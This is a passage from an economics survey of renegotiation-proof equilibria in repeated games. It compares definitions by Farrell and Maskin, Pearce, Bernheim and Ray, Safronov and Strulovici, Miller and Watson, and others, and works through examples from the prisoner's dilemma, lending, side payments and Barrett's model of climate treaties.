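Farrell and Maskin state that no SRP equilibrium exists in this game once δ is close enough to 1. They call the full proof complicated and prove a weaker claim, that no single equilibrium is SRP for every δ near 1. In other games that lack SRP equilibria at a particular δ, they reappear as δ approaches 1. Price competition also doesn't always rule out SRP equilibria. In Maskin and Tirole's 1988 dynamic pricing model, patient firms have an SRP equilibrium in which they share the monopoly profit.

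A wasteful punishment can survive renegotiation if the punisher could not do better under any WRP equilibrium. In the advertising game, the firms can earn 3 between them, but neither can get more than 2 in a WRP equilibrium. Firm 1's punishment is to advertise heavily while firm 2 runs a dirty campaign, which gives −2 to firm 1 and 2 to firm 2. If the firms then returned to an equal split of 1.5 each, both would prefer some other efficient split to the punishment. Farrell and Maskin instead have them move to the efficient WRP split that is worst for firm 1, which gives averages of 1 to firm 1 and 2 to firm 2. Firm 2 then expects 2 throughout and has no reason to agree to a change, since no WRP equilibrium gives it more. With such punishments, every efficient split between (1, 2) and (2, 1) is SRP for patient firms.

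The same repair fails in the Bertrand duopoly. The efficient WRP terms that are worst for firm 1 give it about 0.318 and firm 2 0.682. A lottery that earns firm 2 as much as 0.682 lets firm 1 get 0.318 by cheating, so the threat no longer makes cheating worse than complying.

### Challengers that are themselves open to challenge

Farrell and Maskin also suspect that SRP rules out too much. It rejects an equilibrium if both players would prefer some other WRP equilibrium to one of its continuations, even though that alternative may not be credible, since being WRP is not enough for credibility.

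In *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, Bernheim and Ray (1989) let players consider whether a set of continuations that challenges another can itself be challenged. A set of continuations is internally consistent if it satisfies the WRP condition. One internally consistent set directly dominates another if some continuation in the first is better for both players than some continuation in the second. It dominates the other if a finite chain of direct dominations leads from the first to the second. An internally consistent set is consistent if it dominates every internally consistent set that dominates it.

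In the Bertrand example, the equal split and the split of 0.46 and 0.54 each directly dominate the other, so neither challenge is decisive under Bernheim and Ray's definition, though a consistent set would also have to withstand every other challenger. Players tempted to leave the equal split can foresee that they would also want to leave the new agreement after certain breaches. Bernheim and Ray prove that a consistent set always exists, which is their definition's main advantage over SRP.

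Farrell and Maskin find the reflection not fully convincing, especially when the challenger is also consistent. The players want to switch now, and the new agreement's weakness may lie in a punishment they never expect to reach. Consistency can also have odd consequences. Bernheim and Ray found that only cyclic behaviour is consistent in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma for some intermediate values of δ.

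Farrell and Maskin's compromise, relatively strong renegotiation-proofness, keeps as many challengers as possible. The challengers are a collection of WRP equilibria chosen so that there is some equilibrium whose continuations can all be defended against them, and adding any more WRP equilibria would make this impossible. Such an equilibrium exists for every discount factor. If an SRP equilibrium exists, the collection includes every WRP equilibrium and the two definitions agree.

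### The least that anyone gets

Pearce's principle in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987) is that players do not renegotiate to an agreement if, after some history, they would all want to abandon its continuation and start it again. Suppose one period of mutual defection is due as a punishment in the prisoner's dilemma, and one player proposes skipping it and restarting the same agreement. The proposal is not believable because the restarted agreement relies on the same punishment, which both players would want to skip after the next defection.

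Pearce's definition therefore allows a punishment that both players would like to skip, which WRP forbids. In Farrell and Maskin's account, Pearce requires that no continuation be worse for both players than the worst continuation of some other self-supporting agreement, meaning one whose own continuations supply all the rewards and punishments it needs. Grim trigger still fails because its punishment is worth 0 to each player, while at δ = 0.9 penance always gives each player at least 1.7.

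Renegotiation reduces welfare much less under Pearce's definition, and Farrell and Maskin report that the loss vanishes as δ approaches 1. In their stone-scissors-paper game, the players cannot get more than 1/3 each under WRP. Under Pearce's definition, they can take turns winning, for about 1/2 each, and punish a deviation with a few periods of ordinary play at 1/3 each. Very patient players lose little from a few bad periods, so no other agreement can have a much better worst case.

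Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, develop the comparison of worst cases for symmetric games, in which the players are in the same position. They consider only these games because economists lack a satisfying theory of bargaining power, and in a symmetric game one can assume that the players have equal power. In their consistent bargaining equilibrium, a player can credibly object to a low continuation payoff if another self-enforcing agreement gives every player more than that after every history.

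In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out penance, which WRP allows. An offender who is about to do penance at δ = 0.9 expects 1.7. The agreement with one period of mutual defection never gives anyone less than 1.8, so the offender has a credible objection, even though the punisher would lose by the change. WRP rules out a punishment if both players want to leave it, whereas the definition from Abreu and colleagues rules it out if a single player can complain that it is harsher than anything the players need. The choice between them depends on whether a punisher who gains from a punishment can block a change to it.

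A gentler penance avoids this particular objection without giving both players a reason to cancel it. If the offender cooperates while the victim defects with probability 0.4 instead of for certain, the offender's expected payoff is 1.88 and the victim's is 2.04. This penance still deters defection at δ = 0.9, provided the players can observe the randomization.

Agreements that pass these worst-case tests exist under mild conditions. An agreement passes if its lowest continuation payoff is at least as high as that of every other agreement.

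### What a set of continuations can support

Ray's objection is to the idea of internal consistency itself. In his 2006 lecture notes, Ray illustrates it with this stage game:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: middle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players expect to play either the equilibrium worth (1, 2) or the one worth (2, 1) from tomorrow on. Neither is better for both players, so the two continuations form a WRP set. But the same expectations support better plans. In this table, the players can choose the cell worth 8 to each today, since a player who deviates from it alone gets 0. If they do this once and then play the (1, 2) equilibrium, their average payoffs are 1.7 and 2.6 at δ = 0.9, which both prefer to playing (1, 2) from the start.

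The objection also applies when the players need a threat to reach the top-left cell. Suppose a player could get 9 by deviating from it. The players can average about 1.5 each by switching between the two lesser equilibria, and they can punish a deviator by staying with the equilibrium that gives that player 1. At δ = 0.9, playing the top-left cell today and switching afterward is worth about 2.15 to each player, while deviating is worth 1.8. So the original pair of continuations supports a plan that both players prefer to either member of the pair.

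Players who believe in the original set therefore have reason to abandon it. *Internally Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium Sets* (Ray, 1994) studies a stricter kind of consistency. If the players list everything that a set of continuations can support and discard whatever is worse for both than something else on the list, they must be left with the set they started with. The original complaint about WRP still applies, because permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma supports only itself and therefore passes this test.

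### Games with a last period

When the players know which period is the last, they can work backward from it to find which agreements are available. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, study what happens to these agreements as the number of periods grows. In the last period, the players can choose only among the equilibria of the stage game, and they discard any that is worse for both than another. One period earlier, they find the two-period plans that the remaining equilibria can support as rewards and punishments, and again discard any that is worse for both than another. They repeat this step for each earlier period.

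This recursion always leaves at least one plan, but it may leave only one. In the prisoner's dilemma, that plan is to defect throughout. In Ray's two-period game with equilibria worth 3 and 1 to each player, the players discard the one worth 1 and get 3 in every period, however long the game. Benoit and Krishna prove that as the horizon grows, the possible payoffs shrink towards either a single point or a connected part of the efficient frontier. In the second case, the players lose little or nothing by renegotiating repeatedly.

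Before the limit, cooperation can rise and fall in a pattern unrelated to anyone's behaviour. In Ray's example, a lender offers a borrower loans at a fixed interest rate r. The lender also chooses whether the borrower invests in a good project, which earns the borrower α per unit of loan, or a bad one, which earns a smaller amount β. The lender is indifferent between the two projects. A borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty π, so in a single period the borrower repays loans up to π/(1 + r). With a penalty of 110 and interest of 10 per cent, the largest loan the borrower repays is 100.

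Both projects are possible in the last period. The borrower prefers the good one, but the lender gets the same interest either way, so the borrower and lender have no shared reason to discard the bad one. The lender can therefore threaten to require the bad project after a default. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.17, the borrower would lose 33 on a loan of 100. With this threat, and ignoring discounting, the borrower repays up to 110 + 33 = 143, which supports a first loan of 130.

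Ray adds a limit on the size of loan the bad project can absorb, for example 120. With two periods left, the lender can then no longer credibly threaten to require the bad project, because both sides prefer a loan of 130 for the good project to a loan of 120 for the bad one. That leaves the same single plan for the last two periods whether or not the borrower defaulted earlier, so with three periods left the lender has no threat and can lend only 100. With four periods left, the lender can threaten to require the bad project for that next loan of 100, so it can lend 130 again. Over a long relationship the loans alternate between 130 and 100, although nobody ever defaults. With a somewhat higher limit, cooperation takes more periods to build up before it breaks down.

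The economist Saikat Datta connects these finite games to Ray's 1994 definition. If the sets of surviving payoffs converge as the horizon grows, their limit is almost an internally renegotiation-proof set of the infinitely repeated game. If the payoff sets keep changing, for example in a cycle, their limit points can resemble a collection of internally renegotiation-proof sets that varies over time.

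### If the past should not matter

All these definitions let players treat two identical futures differently because of what happened before. One could object that the past should not affect behaviour at all, since it cannot be changed. *Credible equilibrium* (Ismail, 2022), a preliminary draft, comes close to this position. Its definition compares the games that remain at the same date after different histories. If a player's strategy differs between them, that player's payoff must be the same in both. Otherwise the player would give up something by acting on the past.

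A credible equilibrium in this sense always exists, and if each stage game has only one equilibrium, the players must repeat it. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection in every period survives, however patient the players are. Punishing must leave the punisher's payoff unchanged, so grim trigger fails because it lowers that payoff, and penance fails because it raises it. By the same logic, a player who gets 2.1 by exacting penance and 2 by cooperating would never cooperate as agreed. A threat can survive if carrying it out leaves the punisher's payoff unchanged, like the lender's threat to require the bad project in the last period.

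Farrell and Maskin reject the view that the past cannot matter, because that view would leave no threats at all. Ismail's version does allow a threat when the punisher is indifferent. Pearce likewise argues that past play, and perhaps the agreement in force at the time, must affect what players expect and which proposals they believe. This position seems to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma better. Ismail's definition rules out that cooperation, even though a punisher exacting penance from a defector would refuse to pardon it. Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim give the past even more influence, through social norms that survive a renegotiation.

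### The verdicts compared

Bergin and MacLeod (1989) analyzed the competing definitions axiomatically and formalized some of the logical relationships between them. The verdicts below assume the standard prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, a one-period penance, and an infinite horizon except where the definition requires a last period.

| Definition | What it compares | Always exists? | Grim trigger | Penance |
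|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRP | An agreement's continuations with one another | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Strong perfection | Each continuation with every feasible outcome | No | Fails | Passes |
| SRP | Each continuation with every WRP equilibrium | No | Fails | Passes |
| Relatively strong renegotiation-proofness | Each continuation with the largest collection of WRP equilibria it can withstand | Yes | Fails | Passes |
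| Bernheim and Ray's consistency | Internally consistent sets, through chains of domination | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| Pearce | Each continuation with the worst case of other self-supporting agreements | Yes, if some agreement has the best worst case | Fails | Passes |
| Abreu and colleagues | Each player's payoff with the lowest payoff to anyone under other agreements | Yes, if some agreement has the best worst case | Fails | Fails, because it is harsher than necessary |
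| Ray (1994) | A set of continuations with everything it can support | Almost, if the finite-horizon sets converge | Fails | Escapes the objection, because nothing feasible is better for both |
| Benoit and Krishna | Plans for the remaining periods with one another, working back from the last period | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Ismail | A player's payoffs at the same date after different histories | Yes | Fails | Fails |

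## Negotiation as a move in the game, and side payments

Most of the earlier definitions assume that players switch to another agreement whenever both prefer it and can rely on it. They leave out that one player has to propose the change, that the other may refuse, and that either step can affect what happens next. Goldlücke and Kranz suggest in *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) that renegotiation normally has to benefit both players because they can fall back on the original plan if the talks fail. But if refusal can lead to a different outcome, a player may turn down an offer that is better than the original plan, and a partner who expects this may never make the offer.

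### A stage for proposals

Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, add a stage for proposals to each period of a two-player repeated game. A period then runs as follows:

1. Both players see the same random draw, which helps them coordinate, and then choose their actions simultaneously.
2. They observe the actions and collect the period's payoffs.
3. With some probability, one player gets a chance to propose a new plan for the rest of the game. Both are equally likely to get it, and a player who does can stay silent without the other finding out.
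4. The other player accepts or refuses. After an acceptance, the new plan starts in the next period. After a refusal, play may depend on who proposed what.

Safronov and Strulovici call an equilibrium of this larger game a norm, and it covers proposals as well as actions. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018), a later version of the work, defines a norm as contestable if the players carry out any proposal that one makes and the other accepts. Without this condition, the players could ignore all proposals, and every equilibrium of the original game would remain possible.

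Safronov and Strulovici's main example is a pair of coworkers, Ann and Bob, whose uncooperative routine is worth 0.5 to each. Ann could propose a cooperative arrangement worth 1 to each. But if Bob's refusal leads to a continuation worth 2 to him and 0 to her, he will refuse, so she doesn't propose it. They compare Bob to someone who turns down a bribe, exposes it and receives a reward.

The same device can protect a mutual punishment in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after a defection both players cooperate in only one period out of four, for an average of about 0.5 each. Both would rather return to full cooperation, worth 2 each, so this plan alone is not weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP). Now suppose that a player who proposes returning to full cooperation and is refused must then cooperate in every period, while the refuser defects in three periods out of five. If the players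 are patient, the proposer averages about 0.2 and the refuser about 2.6. Neither player will propose the return, because the other would refuse in order to get 2.6 instead of 2, leaving the proposer with 0.2 instead of 0.5.

A norm of this kind can still allow some proposals. In the punishments Safronov and Strulovici construct for their proof, an offender who gets to propose is supposed to ask for a small improvement, and the other player is supposed to accept. If the offender asks for more, the other player refuses, and the players move to an efficient continuation that gives the offender only half of the small improvement.

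### How bad a norm can be

No norm can deter player 1 from proposing the outcome that player 2 likes best among those that give each player at least its floor, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. No reward for refusing can give player 2 more, so player 1 can secure its own payoff from that outcome whenever it has a chance to propose.

This gives a sufficient condition for a pair of average payoffs to survive. If each player gets more than the floor and more than they would get in the partner's favourite outcome, sufficiently patient players can sustain the payoffs however often they can make proposals. The necessary condition depends on the frequency of proposals. Where the partner's favourite outcome gives a player more than the floor, that player must average at least

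floor + q/(2 + q) × (payoff in the partner's favourite outcome − floor).

q is the average number of chances to propose, counting both players, in 1/(1 − δ) periods (1,000 periods at δ = 0.999). The guarantee is partial because the partner can hold a player to the floor until that player's next chance to propose. If the floor is 0 and the partner's favourite outcome gives the player a payoff of 1, the player is guaranteed at least 0.5 when q is 2 and at least 0.9 when q is 18. As proposals become more frequent, the guarantee approaches 1, and the necessary and sufficient conditions become the same except at the boundary.

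How many agreements frequent proposals rule out depends on how far the players' interests conflict. If both players have the same favourite outcome, only that outcome survives when proposals are frequent. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2's favourite outcome gives player 2 about 2.67 and player 1 0. Since 0 is player 1's floor, even very frequent proposals rule out no agreement that gives both players more than 0. Giving both players more than 0 is a sufficient condition for an agreement to survive, but it does not settle the case of exactly 0, which is what grim trigger gives during its punishment.

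The right to propose also gives a player bargaining power. If player 1 can propose very often and player 2 never can, player 1's guaranteed payoff rises to the full payoff in player 2's favourite outcome, while player 2's falls to the minimum.

Too many opportunities to renegotiate can leave no stable norm. Safronov and Strulovici normally assume that the chance of a proposal in each period falls as the players become more patient. If that chance stays fixed instead, a punishment lasts only a few periods on average before the players renegotiate it, however patient they are. In some games this is too short to deter a breach, so no contestable norm exists.

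### Insisting on the original agreement

An older way to protect punishments is to let any player insist on returning to the original agreement, even after the players have agreed to depart from it. Peter DeMarzo took this approach in 1988, and Asheim took it in *Extending Renegotiation-Proofness To Infinite Horizon Games* (1991). Asheim argues that this makes a pardon unsafe because the partner can exploit it.

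Suppose the agreement in the prisoner's dilemma punishes a defection with one period of mutual defection, after which cooperation resumes. Player 1 defects, and the two agree to skip the punishment and cooperate at once. If player 2 defects anyway, player 2 gets 3 and player 1 gets −1. Player 2 can then point out that the original agreement called for defection in that period and cooperation from the next. Player 1 foresees this and also defects, so the punishment takes place after all.

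The argument works only if the original agreement still binds the players after the pardon. Farrell and Maskin would treat the pardon as a new agreement with its own punishments, under which player 2's defection would be an offence. It is not obvious why a promise made before the offence should bind the players more than one they both made after it. One possible reason is that the offence has damaged trust. In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, Matthew Rabin assumes that players are likely to distrust the promises of someone who cheated early in the game. This assumption allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach in some games, but in others it rules out efficient equilibria even for very patient players.

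### Bargaining over the punishment

In Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, the outcome of negotiation depends on what the players would do if it failed. In each period, the players negotiate, and can pay each other immediately, before choosing their actions. If they disagree, no money changes hands and they follow a plan set for that case until they can negotiate again in the next period. The plan may depend on past offences, but it must not let either player gain by deviating unilaterally.

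In equilibrium, the players always agree on the plan with the highest total payoff among those they can sustain. They divide the surplus, which is the gain in total payoff over disagreement, according to fixed bargaining weights.

For example, suppose δ = 1/2 and player 1 has just defected in the standard prisoner's dilemma. If the talks fail, player 1 does penance for one period, which gives player 1 an average of 0.5 and player 2 an average of 2.5, or 3 in total. If they cooperate immediately, the total is 4. With equal bargaining weights they split the extra 1 equally, so player 1 averages 1 and player 2 averages 3. A single payment of 2 from player 1 to player 2, followed by cooperation, achieves this.

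The payoffs in the period after the offence show what the payment replaces:

| | Offender | Victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penance | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Free pardon | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fine of 2, then cooperation | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Penance is efficient when the players can't pay each other, but when they can, it wastes 2 per period. Any fine between 1 and 3 leaves both players better off than penance, and the victim still has no reason to pardon the defector for free.

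The fine must also be large enough to deter defection. Defecting gains the offender 1 today, so a fine due tomorrow must be at least 1/δ. At δ = 1/2 the minimum is 2, which the negotiated fine just meets. Penance deters defection at a δ of only 1/3. The fine is a weaker deterrent because the offender keeps half of what the players save by avoiding the penance. In this example, the ability to bargain makes cooperation harder for less patient players.

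Bargaining power matters for the same reason. If player 1 had all of it, player 2 would get no more from the fine than from the penance, so the fine would be only 1. That is too little to deter player 1 from gaining 1 in the previous period, unless the ordinary terms of the agreement also changed to give player 1 more to lose. Miller and Watson find that in some games the distribution of bargaining power has a large effect on the total payoff.

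Their equilibrium exists at every discount factor if the stage game is finite, and the total payoff is always unique. They also argue that wasteful play after failed talks is realistic, since workers strike and firms lock workers out. But the players in the model always agree, so explaining why strikes happen would require adding a feature such as private information or overoptimism.

Focusing on efficient equilibria creates a different problem when players make long-term decisions, such as investments. Goldlücke and Kranz (2022) show in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up* that even renegotiation-proof equilibria can fail to reflect how today's actions affect the players' later bargaining positions. In their alternative, the players negotiate repeatedly over how to continue.

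### If the offender refuses to pay

Fines must be backed by some inefficient punishment for offenders who refuse to pay. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, consider an agreement that keeps the players cooperating and imposes a larger fine for each successive offence. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player could defect in every period, refuse to pay the fines and get at least 3 each time. Each player would therefore need an average of at least 3 per period to stay in the agreement, but cooperation yields only 4 per period in total.

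In the example with a fine of 2, the penance gives player 1 a reason to pay. If player 1 refuses, player 2 defects in that same period while player 1 is supposed to cooperate. Player 1 then averages 0.5, compared with 1 from paying. Refusing the penance as well also averages 0.5, because player 1 gets 0 today, the same as from paying the fine and cooperating, and faces the same demand tomorrow. Player 2 won't forgive the fine, because player 2 gets more from the penance. Both players would prefer a late payment to the penance, but under Miller and Watson's rules they have to wait for the next negotiation.

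Baliga and Evans assume that players choose their payments and actions simultaneously, so a player can respond to a refusal only in the next period. They also require strong renegotiation-proofness (SRP), which tests an agreement against every other WRP equilibrium. In their model, each player receives a fixed amount of money or some other transferable good in every period and can't save it. This amount must exceed three times the largest gain or loss in the stage game, so it must exceed 9 in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

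Some games without side payments have no SRP equilibrium for patient players. Baliga and Evans prove that almost every finite two-player game with side payments has an SRP equilibrium if the players are patient enough. As δ approaches 1, all SRP payoffs approach efficiency, and patient players can sustain any efficient division that gives each player more than the floor.

The punishments in their proof are severe. For one period, the offender pays a fine while the players take the actions that begin the offender's worst WRP equilibrium. They then return to efficient play, but the offender gives the other player almost all of the gains from cooperation in every period, unless that player commits an offence.

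A single fine would not be enough for SRP, because it has little effect on the average payoff of a very patient player. After a one-period punishment with a modest fine, the expected payoffs would be close to those of ordinary cooperation but slightly inefficient, and both players would do better under some other WRP agreement. A larger fine would solve this, but the amount needed grows without limit as δ approaches 1 and would eventually exceed the players' budgets. The lasting change in terms lowers the offender's payoff so much that the punisher already gets at least as much as in any WRP equilibrium, and so has no reason to accept another agreement.

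Baliga and Evans acknowledge that an offender might refuse to pay because the terms seem unfair, even if refusing leaves it worse off. They reply that the unequal terms are not clearly unfair to an offender that voluntarily accepted the agreement and then broke it, and that the players in their model care only about their own payoffs. If players cared about fairness, or sometimes broke the agreement by accident, such harsh terms would be harder to defend.

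### Renegotiating the rule against proposals

The main objection to Safronov and Strulovici's result is that the players could renegotiate the norm against proposing pardons. A player in the bad routine could ask the other to forget the norm, including its penalty for making such requests, and cooperate. Safronov and Strulovici answer that their model already covers this kind of request. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the other player gets 2 by accepting the request and 2.6 by refusing it, however the proposer phrases it.

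The objection can be repeated at a higher level, since the players might propose new rules for changing the rules, and so on. Safronov and Strulovici show that no set of proposals can end this regress by including a response to every possible later proposal. Such a set would have to contain all its own subsets, and Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. They avoid the regress by defining each proposal only by the payoffs it leads to. A proposal to abolish the penalty for proposing then counts as an offer of 2 each, like any other proposal with that result.

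The players also have no shared reason to cancel the refuser's reward, because the continuation that gives the proposer 0.2 and the refuser 2.6 is efficient, so no other continuation is better for both. The norm is therefore stable once both players expect refusal to be rewarded this way.

The answer is less convincing about why they would expect it. Farrell and Maskin assume that competent negotiators can easily find a credible agreement they both prefer, and such players would be unlikely to settle on a norm that punishes them for suggesting one. Miller and Watson exclude these norms with their assumption of No-Fault Disagreement, under which play after failed talks cannot depend on who proposed what, so refusing a proposal earns no special reward. Safronov and Strulovici show that a bad norm can last among patient players who can talk freely, but they do not show that such players would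 adopt it.

The effect of money also depends on this assumption. Under No-Fault Disagreement, unlimited payments lead to efficiency. Under Safronov and Strulovici's rules, payments can make inefficiency possible. Suppose two players each get 1 if they coordinate and 0 if they don't. If they can't pay each other and proposals are frequent, they end up coordinating. With payments, a norm can require anyone whose proposal is refused to pay the refuser, leaving the proposer with, for example, 0.2 and the refuser with 1.8. This norm can keep both players in a routine worth only 0.5 each.

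In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) describes newer work with Strulovici in which players agree on efficient cooperation whenever they get a chance to renegotiate and, subject to that, use the shortest punishment that deters cheating. In a price-setting cartel, a firm that undercuts its partner can take almost the whole monopoly profit for one period before a price war begins. At δ = 0.9, a one-period price war deters this only if each firm's regular share is at least about 0.53, which both firms cannot have at once. With a two-period war, 0.37 each is enough. In the shortest war that works, the two minimum shares add up to exactly 1, so there is only one way to divide the profit.

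Each firm's share is then proportional to what it could gain by cheating. A cartel member therefore benefits from lower production costs, which make cheating more profitable. But in a joint project where cheating means not contributing, lower costs hurt a partner because they make cheating less tempting. The result holds only in two-player games that need an inefficient punishment, and only if the players do not randomize during punishments.

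The prisoner's dilemma is not one of those games, and Safronov writes that renegotiation "has no bite" there, because players can deter defection with penance instead.

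## More than two players: who punishes and who can block a pardon

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, penance survives renegotiation because the player who profits from it can refuse a pardon. In a larger group, most members neither committed the offence nor profit from the punishment, and they may want it stopped. Farrell and Maskin analyze only two players. They state that their results extend to three or more, but doubt that weak and strong renegotiation-proofness are the right concepts there, because a subgroup could renegotiate without the rest.

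Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a test for such subgroups in 1987. An agreement is coalition-proof if no subgroup can profit by jointly departing from it, taking everyone else's actions as fixed. A departure counts only if no smaller group within the subgroup would want to break away in turn. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, notes that this test has technical problems in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models below mostly use simpler tests, and their results depend heavily on whose consent they require for a pardon.

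### Ten players and a shared good

Suppose ten players decide in every period whether to contribute to a shared good. Each contribution takes 1 from the contributor and gives 0.4 to each of the ten players, including the contributor. If all contribute, each gets 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3. If only one player withholds, that player gets 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, a gain of 0.6. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

After a defection, the offender contributes for one period while k other players, the punishers named in the agreement, withhold. The rest are bystanders and contribute as usual. Then all ten contribute again. Anyone who breaks these rules becomes the next offender. The punishment period has 10 − k contributions, so each punisher gets 0.4 × (10 − k), and the offender and the bystanders each get 1 less than that.

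| Punishers (k) | Each punisher | Offender and each bystander | Offender who refuses to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.6 (no bystanders) | 0 |

With only one punisher, even an endless punishment would not deter the offender, who could withhold forever and get 3.2 per period, which is more than it would get by cooperating. Three punishers are too many, because each gets 2.8 during the punishment and would get 3 after a pardon, so all ten players would prefer a pardon.

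With two punishers, each gets 3.2 and refuses the pardon. The offender gains 0.6 from the offence and loses 0.8 a period later (2.2 instead of 3), so the threat deters the offence if 0.8δ ≥ 0.6, or δ ≥ 0.75. The same threshold applies to an offender considering refusing the penance and to a bystander considering withholding too, since each would gain 0.6 and then have to do penance. A two-period penance would not help less patient players, because the offender would refuse it unless δ were at least about 0.87.

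The right number of punishers, k, does not depend on the size of the group. Each punisher saves 1 by withholding its own contribution but loses 0.4 for every contribution the punishers withhold, so punishing leaves it no worse off only if 0.4k is at most 1. A defector loses by refusing the penance forever only if 0.4(k + 1) is more than 1. In this kind of game, the only whole number that meets both conditions is the cost of a contribution divided by its benefit to each player, rounded down. Here 1/0.4 is 2.5, so the right number is two, even in a group of a hundred.

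If everyone who withheld has to do penance, the threat that deters one player easily deters two who withhold together, so joint defection is not the main difficulty. Two players who withhold at the same time gain only 0.2 each, and three would each lose 0.2, because each also loses the benefit of the others' contributions.

The difficulty is that the punishment lowers each of the seven bystanders' payoffs from 3 to 2.2. Together they lose 5.6, while the two punishers gain a total of only 0.4. If the players can pay one another, the bystanders can offer each punisher 0.3 to stop, with each bystander paying less than 0.09. This leaves all ten players better off than they would be under the punishment. The offender then goes unpunished, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter anyone who foresees this deal.

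Deterrence depends on who pays for the pardon. The offender would pay up to 0.8 to avoid the penance, and a payment of at least 0.6/δ would deter the offence just as a fine does. But an offender who expects the bystanders to pay will wait for them to do so. If nobody can make payments or contribute more than 1, the bystanders have nothing to offer in return for a pardon. They could only let the punishers skip contributions, which the punishment already allows.

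So a sanction must be large enough to deter defection, but the group carrying it out must be small enough that at least one player who can block a pardon gains from the sanction. In the example, two punishers meet this requirement if a pardon needs everyone's consent and nobody can buy that consent.

### Barrett's limit on treaties

Economists have studied this problem closely in environmental treaties, because countries that share the benefits of clean air have no higher authority to enforce their promises. Barrett models such a treaty as a repeated prisoner's dilemma among N identical countries with δ close to 1. In each round, every country chooses whether to cut its emissions and then sees what the others did. A country that cuts pays a cost c and gets d for every country that cuts. A country that doesn't cut gets b for every country that does, where b is no larger than d. In the ten-player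 example, c is 1 and both b and d are 0.4.

Barrett's countries follow a strategy called Getting-Even, under which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than any of the others. After a single defection, the offender therefore cooperates alone for one period while all the other countries defect. Each of them gets b from the offender's contribution, whereas a pardon would give it dN − c. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, which means that

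N ≤ (b + c)/d.

With the example's payoffs, the limit is 1.4/0.4 = 3.5, so at most three countries can sustain full cooperation. Punishing gives each punisher 0.4. That is more than the 0.2 each country gets from cooperation in a group of three, but less than the 0.6 it gets in a group of four, where the punishers would rather forgive.

The limit is high only when cooperation is worth little. If b and d are equal, Barrett's condition holds only if full cooperation gives each country no more than a single other country's contribution would. For example, 150 countries can sustain cooperation if b and d are 1 and c is 149, but each country then gives up 149 to receive 150. According to the abstract of the published version, Barrett (1999), *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, three countries can be "too many" for some problems, while 200 can be a "small" number for others.

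Barrett concludes that a smaller group of punishers would not raise the limit, because he requires every country except the offender to prefer the punishment to a pardon. Bystanders never do, since they keep contributing but lose the benefit of the punishers' contributions. He also considers the case where the innocent countries can compensate each other, so that only their total payoff matters. That total is highest when either all of them punish or none do, and the limit stays the same. In the ten-player example, the nine innocent players get 21.8 in total when two of them punish and 27 after a pardon.

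The same payoffs can therefore sustain cooperation among ten players or only three, depending on who can approve a pardon. If a pardon needs everyone's consent, two punishers who gain from the punishment can block it. If the innocent players decide by their joint interest, as Barrett assumes, the bystanders' loss outweighs the punishers' small gain. Barrett's assumption seems better suited to diplomats who bargain over many issues at once and can repay a favour on another than to a group whose members cannot compensate one another.

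Barrett also asks how much it would help if countries always kept the treaties they signed. Each country first decides whether to join, and the members then choose jointly whether to cut emissions. With the example's payoffs, only three of the ten countries would join. Each member would get 0.2, while each outsider would get 1.2 without cutting emissions. If a member left, its payoff would fall to 0, because the other two would each lose 0.2 by continuing to cut emissions and so would stop. If a fourth country joined, its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. The ten countries would get 9 in total, compared with 30 under full cooperation.

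Perfect compliance does not help here because it does not make any country sign. Members also will not agree to stop contributing whenever one country stays out if they would gain by continuing without it. Barrett points out that a different sanction can change the result. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, so members did not have to threaten to damage the ozone layer themselves. He credits these trade restrictions with deterring free-riding.

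*The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Helland and Hovi, 2004) tested Barrett's model on 40 students in Oslo. The students played in groups of five or ten, and after every round the game continued with probability 0.9. A contribution always gave 3 units of experimental money to each group member, but its cost varied. The model predicts more cooperation at a higher cost, because punishing becomes more attractive. In groups of ten, the predicted number of contributors rises from three to five to seven as the cost goes from 6 to 12 to 21. Instead, the share who contributed fell from 49.5 to 33.0 to 22.7 per cent.

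In groups of five, the share fell from 42.7 to 17.1 per cent when the cost doubled, although the model predicted a rise from three contributors to all five. The pattern remained when Helland and Hovi explained the equilibrium and told the students which of them should contribute. The model also predicts that the number of contributors will not depend on group size, but larger groups had far more contributors. These results count against Barrett's model as a forecast of behaviour. They are weaker evidence about renegotiation itself, because the students could not talk to each other and so could not negotiate a pardon.

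### Letting only some members punish

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, credit Froyn and Hovi (2008) with showing that defection by a small number of countries can be a credible threat even when defection by everyone is not. The ten-player example with two punishers works this way. Treaty size no longer matters much, because only the punishers have to gain from the punishment.

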